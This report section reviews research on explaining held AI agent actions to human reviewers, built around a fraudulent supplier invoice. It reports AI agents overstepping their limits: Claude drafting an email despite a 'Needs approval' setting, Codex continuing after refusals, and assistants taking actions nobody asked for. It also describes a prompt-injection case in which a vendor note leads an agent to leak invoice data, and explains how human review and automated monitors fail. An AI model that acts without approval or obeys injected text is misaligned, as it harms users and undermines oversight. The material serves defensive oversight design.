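If the screen shows the agent's statement "supplier confirmed the new account" directly below "invoice matches purchase order", a reviewer could easily assume that the gate checked both. Zhu and Wang recommend keeping the two apart, so the agent's statement should appear in a separate place with a label such as "Agent's statement, not checked".

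AWS wants reviewers to have access to the agent's reasoning, along with the data sources and possible consequences, but Zhu and Wang leave raw reasoning out of their records because it can contain private data or hostile instructions. A company that keeps the reasoning can put it behind a link so that it doesn't distract from the verified facts. Reviewers may not read it, though. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

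The word "verified" also needs care because the company's records can be wrong. "Matches the supplier file, last changed two days ago after an email" takes more space than a green tick, but it shows the reviewer why the file might be wrong.

The age of the evidence also matters. Suppose a clerk phoned the supplier in 2023 to confirm its old account. A screen that shows "Call-back: yes" would be accurate but misleading, because the call didn't confirm the new account. Someone needs to repeat a check that is out of date, or carry out one that was never done. If a record is redacted for privacy, the reviewer should ask someone who is allowed to read it, not assume that it doesn't exist.

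### Buttons that do what their labels promise

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended either to ask the user very often or to let a model decide, with little transparency or user control. Only six of the proposed systems clearly allowed users to change or withdraw a permission.

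A label can also overstate the user's control. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, each permission had the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. The browser's technical log marked the request as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions, although a model's explanation of its own behaviour may not reflect the actual cause. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. They ran these tests in May and June 2026, so Anthropic may have changed both products since.

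A payment screen should state how long an approval lasts and what it covers. "Approve this payment once" is clear, while "Allow" could also cover next month's invoice. AWS advises limiting any standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it revocable. It also suggests excluding riskier actions or asking for reconfirmation at fixed intervals. The record should show whether a person or a model gave each approval.

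Refusals need the same precision. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach. One person they interviewed had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

For the invoice, "Refuse this payment" might leave the agent free to pay the same account in two smaller amounts. "Refuse all payments to this account" would prevent that, if the gate enforces the refusal and doesn't just pass it to the agent as an instruction. The reviewer also needs a way to keep the payment on hold while making the call, and the screen should show when the time runs out and what happens then.

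### Three notices for the invoice

The simplest notice shows only the score:

```
Payment held: €18,400
Risk: 0.82 (high)

[Approve]  [Refuse]
```

The reviewer can use this to decide which held payment to open first, but to decide whether to approve it, they have to search the file or guess. They may well start with the purchase order, find that it matches, and approve the payment without looking at the account.

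A model could add some vague prose:

```
Payment held: €18,400
This payment has some unusual features and may carry
a higher risk of fraud. Please review it carefully.

[Approve]  [Refuse]
```

This gives the reviewer nothing more to check, though it looks more helpful. "Unusual features" could refer to the amount, the time or the account. The reviewer also can't tell when the review is complete, because no particular finding would show that the concern was unfounded.

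The last version names the failing claim and the missing support:

```
PAYMENT ON HOLD
€18,400 to Supplier 2207, account ending 4471
If you approve, the money leaves today.
We may not be able to get it back.
```

NOT CONFIRMED
That this account belongs to the supplier.

LOOKED FOR, NOT FOUND
A call-back or bank letter for this account.
Call log and supplier file checked today, 09:12.

TO SETTLE IT
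Phone the supplier on the number on file since 2023.
Do not use the number in the email about the new account.

MATCHES OUR RECORDS
Purchase order; agent's payment limit

AGENT'S STATEMENT, NOT CHECKED
"Paying the overdue invoice as requested."

Open: [Email]  [Supplier file]  [Call log]

[Record a call]           The gate checks the payment again
[Keep on hold]            Nothing leaves until you decide
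[Refuse this payment]     The supplier's invoice stays open
[Refuse this account]     No payment can go to it
[Approve without a call]  You must give a reason
```

With this notice, the reviewer can call the supplier immediately. If the supplier confirms the account, the reviewer records the call and the gate runs its checks again. If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, the reviewer refuses the account and reports the fraud. If nobody answers, the payment stays on hold.

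The notice is much longer than the other two, which is a drawback when a reviewer has 50 to read. The company can show the first four parts and collapse the rest until the reviewer opens it. The list of matching records should still be easy to reach, because it shows how little the gate has checked. A purchase order can also be fake, and a phone call about the account wouldn't reveal that.

### How much to disclose to whom

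Some other readers shouldn't see the full notice because it could reveal the policy or private data, such as details from the supplier's email. A criminal who learns that the company confirms only accounts less than seven days old can wait a week before sending the invoice.

*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) presents Know, a system that suggests how a user could gain access after a request is denied. It was designed for places where access can depend on conditions like the time of day or the temperature of a room, so a request that worked yesterday may fail today for no obvious reason. Know represents the access policy as a graph of yes-or-no conditions, searches it for changes that would lead to access, and uses cost functions to help choose which changes to suggest. A second policy, the meta-policy, limits which parts of the access policy this feedback may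 disclose.

A payment system can have similar disclosure rules for each reader:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | The full notice, with links to records they may open |
| Agent | "HELD: destination. Do not retry or use another account." |
| Sender of the invoice | "We are checking this payment and will contact you using the details we already have." |

The agent receives only a coarse code because the fraudulent email may be influencing it, and it could pass on whatever it learns. In Zhu and Wang's design, the codes for outside use identify the kind of check that failed, without quoting the sources or describing how the company's systems are connected.

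A coarse code alone doesn't prevent probing. Suppose the gate holds every payment above a secret amount between 1 and 25,000 euros. Someone who can submit test payments and see which ones go through could find the exact amount in at most 15 tries by halving the remaining range each time. So the company also needs to limit repeated attempts and have someone investigate them.

A system that hides many of its conditions may have no explanation left to give, as Chowdary and Sural's tests showed. The notice should then at least include a case number and a person to contact, so that someone with full access can help.

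The person affected may have a legal right to more than this. In case C-203/22 (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to certain automated decisions can demand a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to produce the result. A copy of a complex algorithm isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrets must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

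## Whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same held agent action with different reasons for the hold, such as the claim that failed, a vague rationale or only a score. A reviewer who reads "no call-back record" knows to phone the supplier, but it hasn't been proven that reviewers with such a notice decide better than reviewers without one. The closest experiment varied how much evidence people saw before they approved or denied an action. Most of the other evidence comes from people deciding whether to accept an AI's advice on unrelated tasks, such as judging beer reviews or solving mazes.

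### More evidence on the approval screen

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions that an agent proposed. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine. The action breaks the user's restriction only because of what the agent put into the file several steps earlier.

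Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions. The first screen had only a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details of the request. The third also had the user's original restriction and a chronological log of all earlier events. The fourth, which the researchers call a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but put their combined effect into one statement: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The ledger linked this statement to the events behind it and didn't label the action a violation.

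| Screen | Harmful actions approved (of 120) | Harmless actions approved (of 120) | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People given the short description approved more than half of the harmful actions. The log gave people more facts and lowered this share by 22.5 percentage points, which was most of the improvement. Arranging the same facts as a ledger lowered it by another 8.3 points, but this additional effect is uncertain. After adjusting for task type, workflow length and decision order, the researchers estimate that the ledger format reduced the share by 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true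 difference, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8 points.

People with more facts also refused more harmless actions. Suppose that 17 of every 100 held payments are fraudulent, as in the earlier example, and that the error rates stay the same. Reviewers given the ledger instead of the short description would then stop about five more fraudulent payments and refuse about five more honest ones. If a wrong refusal costs 200 euros, this is worthwhile for invoices of 18,400 euros but not for payments of 50 euros.

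The volunteers' confidence also matched their accuracy better. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence *p* and the result *o*, which is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a person who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. The score was 0.210 with the short description, 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger.

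When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger didn't help. People approved 7 of 30 such actions whether they saw the log or the ledger, possibly because one statement compresses a long chain too much. All the statements in the experiment were correct, and nobody has yet tested whether reviewers notice a wrong one. In a separate test, the software that would produce the statements missed 7 of 120 violations and lacked the evidence to decide on 6 more.

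The study's estimates are rough because it had only 20 people per screen, all unpaid volunteers from social media. It does show that a bare request for approval can offer little protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found something similar with other designs. Under rules that users had written themselves, a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that an agent carried out. But none of the screens in the first study gave a reason for the hold, so that study tested evidence in general rather than a notice that names a failing claim.

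### A list of requirements for finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that is closer to such a notice. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each checked eight answers that an agent had found on the web, four of them wrong. They had the agent's ordinary record of text and screenshots for every answer. For half of the answers, they also had a list of the agent's assumptions and a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, with links to the evidence.

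The participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the lists. The published averages imply that this small difference came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the lists, since people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They found errors faster with the lists, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were also more confident with the lists, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Twelve participants could easily be too few to detect a real gain in accuracy, but the result is a reason to doubt that a list of claims improves decisions on its own.

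The researchers based the marks on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick. A payment gate can avoid this weakness by using the company's own records.

An earlier round with 12 other people compared shorter summaries of an agent's work. Participants spotted 65% of the wrong answers with a list of requirements and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps, although the two displays didn't cover the same mix of tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is another reason not to put an agent's account of its steps at the top of a notice, since an agent that pays a criminal may have followed every step of the company's procedure except the phone call.

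### Explanations and wrong advice

Research on AI advice is older and covers far more people. By 2020, a number of studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI gave advice and explained it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with this evidence:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% | 74.6% |
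| Guessing income group | 65% correct | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% correct | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The people improved, but in every case the AI alone would have done better. The explanations may only have led people to follow the more accurate AI more often. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments with AI advice and points to the same difficulty in one of them. People who judged whether text was deceptive without an explanation did little better than someone who knew only how common deception was.

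Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In experiments with 1,626 participants, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. A comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a written argument for an answer. Some explanations covered only the AI's top answer, some covered its top two, and an adaptive version covered the second only when the AI's confidence was low.

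People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but they did about as well without explanations as with them. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *g* the rise in people's accuracy when the AI is right, and *l* the fall when it is wrong, the overall change is

$$\Delta = a\,g - (1-a)\,l$$

In these experiments, the two terms nearly cancelled. The balance can be worse at a gate, because a hold works like advice to refuse and most held actions may be harmless. A written reason that made reviewers refuse more often regardless of the facts would have the same effect as the large "Refuse" button in the earlier example, which stopped about five honest payments for each fraudulent one.

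A rationale from the acting agent would push the reviewer toward approval, because the agent would be justifying its own action. A reviewer who sees both the agent's reason for paying and the checker's reason for holding the payment has two persuasive texts to compare, and may decide based more on the writing than on the evidence.

Later work has mostly confirmed that adding an explanation isn't enough to improve decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that explanations made no clear difference to how well people and AI performed together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It typically fell short of that better performer on tasks that required a decision, but did better than it on tasks that involved creating something. The combination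 also tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI.

The second-to-last finding is encouraging for a payment gate, because a reviewer who phones the supplier may well be more accurate than the gate.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations help under some conditions. In five experiments, 731 participants had to find the right exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers treated over-reliance as a choice in which people skip checking the advice when the effort outweighs what they expect to gain.

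The researchers varied both the work needed to check the advice and the payment for a correct answer. When harder mazes made checking without help more work, explanations that reduced that work also reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. A larger payment for correct answers also changed how often people followed wrong advice. People use explanations when they save enough work, which revises the earlier picture that people simply ignore explanations or fall for them.

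Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes more generally that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that the person can use it to verify the answer. A description of how the AI reached the answer usually doesn't allow this.

They compare two explanations that both highlight a passage of text. In the first, the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. In the second, the question is whether a film review is positive, and the AI highlights praise for the special effects in the first lines. The reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI and still leave the reader unable to judge the answer.

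The maze shows the same thing for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a route can take a long search, while following a highlighted route takes a moment. With such an explanation, even a poor adviser can be useful. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and a person who always recognises a right answer solves the remaining cases with accuracy *h*, their joint accuracy is

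$$a + (1-a)\,h$$

In an example by Fok and Weld, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. The calculation assumes that the person is as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others, which may not be true if those cases are also hard for people.

Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation enabled verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, people did equally well without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the published studies themselves, so it isn't an independent test. Such summaries can also be uncertain. Fok and Weld count a study of quiz players as a success, but a paper by Bansal and colleagues, which they both worked on, lists it among the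 studies where the AI alone did better.

Their argument also makes faithfulness less important for a single decision. If a reason leads the reviewer to conclusive evidence, it doesn't matter for that decision whether the reason caused the hold. But an unfaithful reason will often lead the reviewer away from that evidence, as in the earlier case of a checker that stops a payment over a missing call but cites the amount. An auditor checking whether the gate works properly needs a faithful reason in any case.

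### What the argument predicts for the invoice

"No call-back record" passes this test. The reviewer can open the call log and see within a minute whether the record exists. If it doesn't, a phone call can settle who owns the account. "Unusual pattern" fails because it gives the reviewer nothing definite to check. If the argument is right, reviewers should make better decisions with the first message, but no experiment has compared the two.

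The evidence on agents only partly supports the idea that explanations improve reviewers' decisions. In the ledger experiment, reviewers approved fewer harmful actions when the screen showed more facts, but the list of requirements for web answers didn't help people find more errors. The list may not have helped because it still left people with a lot to read, whereas a reviewer following the invoice notice makes one phone call. A payment team would have to test whether that difference matters.

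A test of monitoring software, not human reviewers, is also relevant to the vague message. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it used a comparison with the user's own restriction, but only 30 without it. Removing the comparison also raised false alerts from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. The monitor was thus less accurate when it relied on whether an action was generally sensitive instead of which restriction applied.

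Even a checkable claim can leave much unsettled. Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted maze route verifies only one side of the question. If the route works, an exit exists, but a broken route doesn't prove that there is none. The invoice has the same asymmetry:

| What the reviewer finds | What it settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A valid call record that the gate missed | Someone confirmed the account | Whether the order behind the invoice is genuine |
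| No call record | The company's rule is not met | Whether the account belongs to the supplier |
| The supplier confirms the account by phone | Who owns the account | Whether the order behind the invoice is genuine |
| The supplier knows nothing about the change | The payment must not go out | Who sent the email |

The reviewer also needs enough knowledge to recognise valid evidence. A clerk who doesn't know why the phone number in the email can't be trusted could complete the check quickly but wrongly, by calling the criminal and recording a successful confirmation.

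Reviewers can't verify the answers to some questions at the time of the decision. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a model's reasons for predicting it don't change that. Where possible, a gate should therefore turn a prediction such as "probably fraud" into a question about a present fact, such as who owns the account today.

Most studies count every case in which a person follows wrong advice as over-reliance. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether following the advice was the better strategy given what the person knew. Suppose a reviewer calls the right number to verify a payment, but the employee who answers is working with the criminal. Approving the payment turns out to be a mistake, yet the reviewer did what a good procedure requires. The usual definition counts this as over-reliance, just as it would if the reviewer had approved the payment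 without calling.

### Reasons without content

People may respond to a reason even when it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, a person asked to go first at a copying machine. For five pages, 60% of people agreed when the person gave no reason, 94% when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% when the reason was only "because I have to make copies". For 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when the person said they were in a rush.

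In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) divided 30 people who used a prototype meal recommender into three groups. One group received no explanations, one received real explanations, and one received placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but contain no information. People reported similar levels of trust with the placebic and the real explanations. The study was small and measured trust, not whether people made worse decisions.

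The notice that mentions only "unusual features" is close to a placebic explanation, so it could make reviewers trust the hold more. The copying experiment suggests that people may look for real reasons when more is at stake, but a reviewer with 50 payments to decide may not treat each one as a large request.

The same tendency could influence how companies train their systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which reviewers approve actions because the rationale reads well, the company counts those approvals as success, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it. A company can reduce the risk by scoring decisions against what later turned out to be true instead of against approvals.

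### The fault that the notice doesn't name

A specific reason can also make the review too narrow. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment with the list of requirements, people often checked the parts where the right answer was easy to establish, such as a calculation, and missed an error elsewhere. "No call-back record" is similarly easy to check, so a reviewer may phone the supplier, confirm the account and approve the payment without noticing that the purchase order is forged.

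The same can happen if the reviewer finds the missing call record and concludes that the hold was a mistake. If the message had been vague, they might have searched longer and found the forged order.

Whether the narrow message is still better depends on how often the named fault is the real one. Suppose it is the real one in a share *q* of the fraudulent payments that the gate holds for this reason. A reviewer who checks only that claim, and always gets it right, catches the share *q*. A reviewer without guidance catches a share *d* by searching the file. Naming the claim then catches more fraud when

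$$q > d$$

The fraud analysts at the online retailer caught about half of the fraud from the order data alone. If a company's reviewers did equally well, naming the account would help if more than half of the fraudulent payments with this notice involved a false account. This comparison deliberately understates the benefit of naming the account, since some reviewers will look further after the call. A company can estimate this share, *q*, from past cases.

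### Making reviewers think first

Another approach changes when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied cognitive forcing, which means arranging a task so that people have to think for themselves. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. Some worked without an AI, and some received its advice immediately, with an explanation. Under the three forcing designs, people had to make their own choice first, wait before the advice appeared, or click to see it.

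The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and its explanation immediately, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chooses its review screen by staff satisfaction could reject the most effective design.

Mitchell and colleagues apply similar ideas to agents. In what they call pre-commitment, a reviewer records their own view or decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. This should keep the reviewer from anchoring, or staying too close to the recommendation, and it leaves a record for auditors. They also suggest "reasoning probes" at important moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" These are two of about two dozen measures they propose, and they expect a company to need several together. Theirs is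 a position paper and contains no experiment.

The forcing study partly tests pre-commitment, because one of its designs required people to choose before they saw the advice. In the census experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people also predicted first, and the AI's confidence scores didn't make their final answers more accurate. People in both studies recorded a choice but not their reasons, so neither study shows whether writing down a reason adds anything.

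Strict pre-commitment is risky for the held invoice. If the screen hides the failing claim until the reviewer has formed a view, the reviewer may check the purchase order, decide to approve, and then defend that decision. It is safer to hide the agent's argument for the payment, show the failing claim at once, and require a reason only for "Approve without a call". A reviewer who has to complete the sentence "I can approve this without a call because..." may notice that their only reason is that the email looked genuine.

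One extra minute on each of 50 held payments adds up to 50 minutes, and reviewers may eventually enter "checked, OK" every time. Asking the question only about approvals that go against a failing claim keeps it rare enough for reviewers to answer carefully.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that decision-support systems stop recommending answers. Ordinary systems recommend an answer and then justify it, so the person can do little except agree or disagree. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the person considers the possible answers and the machine supplies evidence for and against each.

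The reviewer of the invoice has two explanations of the new account to consider:

| | The supplier changed banks | A criminal sent the email |
|---|---|---|
| Email asks for a new account | Expected | Expected |
| Invoice matches the purchase order | Expected | Expected, since the company really owes the money |
| Supplier confirms by phone, on the number on file | Expected | Very unlikely |
| Supplier knows nothing about a new account | Very unlikely | Expected |

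The first two rows don't help to choose between the explanations, however reassuring a matching purchase order looks. Statisticians express this as the weight of evidence, which compares how probable a piece of evidence *e* is under each explanation:

$$w(e) = \log\frac{P(e \mid \text{genuine})}{P(e \mid \text{fraud})}$$

A matching order is about equally probable in both cases, so the ratio is close to 1 and the weight close to 0. Suppose that the supplier would confirm a genuine change in 99% of calls, and that a caller would get a false confirmation in 2% of frauds. If the chance of fraud was 17% before the call, a confirmation reduces it to

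$$\frac{0.17 \times 0.02}{0.17 \times 0.02 + 0.83 \times 0.99} \approx 0.4\%$$

This risk is below 1.1%, the level above which refusing the invoice costs less than approving it. With these invented but plausible numbers, one phone call is enough to justify the payment, but the risk would stay at 17% no matter how many orders matched.

In a pilot with 150 people and 50 beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues compared highlights for only the AI's answer with highlights for both possible answers. Seeing both made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they were more accurate overall with highlights for only the AI's answer. Everyone still saw the AI's recommendation, so the pilot didn't test the design Miller proposes.

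In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version that gave the weight of evidence for each option but no recommendation. People decided more accurately than with a recommendation and relied less on the AI when it was wrong, though they also ignored it slightly more often when it was right. The test didn't involve held actions, which are harder to present neutrally because the reviewer already knows that the gate stopped them.

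## What repeated review does to attention

In most of the experiments on explanations, people judged at most a few dozen cases, and often half were wrong. A reviewer at a busy gate decides far more cases, and nearly all the actions may be harmless. If the reviewer stops reading the notices, naming the failing claim in them won't help.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code can present before it starts work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through individual prompts without reading them.

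The approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. In OpenAI's snapshot of its own use, the automated checker approved 713 of 720 requests, so it refused a smaller share than Claude Code's users do. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another way to build a feature, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a harmful step in a plan.

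Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

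The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on the commands the checker released. They caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

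The testers also approved 800 of the 937 commands that the checker blocked. If a company sends blocked commands to a person with only an ordinary approval prompt, the person may well approve most of them. But the testers didn't know about the blocks and weren't given a reason for them. The study didn't vary the explanation, so it doesn't show how they would have responded to a notice that named the problem.

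Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how the vendor chose where to place the command.

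There are other reasons to treat the 13.6% with caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a deleted file, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the checker refused in this study, so the figures cover only mistaken approvals.

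Data from real work support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

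### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

In August 2026, Yan tested 113 people without a software background on everyday tasks. They supervised a simulated assistant for one day, during which it proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

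One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions by itself and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Approval of every action | Screening by a model | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
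| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking them to approve or reject each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The rules blocked less mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved most of the overreach they were asked about. In this simulation, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked two cases of overreach without stopping any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

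The group whose prompts a model screened first is the most relevant to a gate. The model had removed eight harmless actions, so seven of every ten remaining prompts were overreach. Yet participants in this group blocked no more of the overreach than those who saw every action. They blocked slightly less, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

One possible reason is that the participants didn't know why a prompt had appeared. They had read in the instructions that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, but the prompts described only the action. A prompt for travel insurance didn't mention that the user had never asked for insurance. Prompts that explained why they appeared might have changed the result, but Yan didn't test any.

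Some approvals were reasonable. Between 84% and 100% of participants who saw the prompt approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have welcomed the call. Other approvals are harder to defend. In the group with rules, 56 prompts concerned overreach that the same person had answered "never" to in questions before the task, and participants approved 24 of these prompts.

Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people only for the group with rules. The result doesn't depend on these later recruits, since the gap in the original random sample was 25.0 points. The 66.8% figure is less reliable because it leaves out people whose "never" rules had already blocked the action. The session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show what weeks of prompts would do, and it involved no real money. Overreach was common, so the experiment doesn't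 show how people respond when harm is rare.

### Why people miss rare targets

The clearest evidence on rare harm comes from visual search, in which people look for an object such as a knife in an X-ray image of a bag. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

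People could miss more because they see less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting a target. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Let *H* be the share of targets that a person reports and *F* the share of harmless images in which they wrongly report one. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

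Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the person tells targets from harmless images. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence they require before reporting a target. Suppose a person misses 7% of targets and reports a target in 7% of harmless images. This gives *d*′ ≈ 2.95 and *c* = 0. If *d*′ stays the same but *c* rises to 0.95, the person misses 30% of targets and reports a target in only 0.8% of harmless images.

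Real data mostly show this pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by a large amount, but sensitivity did not clearly change. The criterion shifted about as much for professionals such as radiologists as it did for beginners. The pooled estimate of the shift may be too high, because small studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

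Some of this shift is reasonable, because when fraud is rare, a suspicious detail is more likely to have an innocent explanation. But how much evidence a reviewer should require also depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. A reviewer who adapts only to how rare fraud is will require too much evidence before refusing an 18,400-euro payment.

The effect also appears at work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when many of the images they read contained one. Detection can be worse when targets are even rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined data from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely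 to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Unlike the targets in these images, the fraud in a held payment isn't visible on the screen, so the reviewer has to open the call log or phone the supplier. Reviewers could be less willing to do this when fraud is rare, but the search studies didn't test that. The studies of approval prompts are consistent with it. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of harmful actions when half of the actions were harmful and they saw only a short description, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% when a whole session contained only one harmful action. The tasks and the people also differed, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to rarity.

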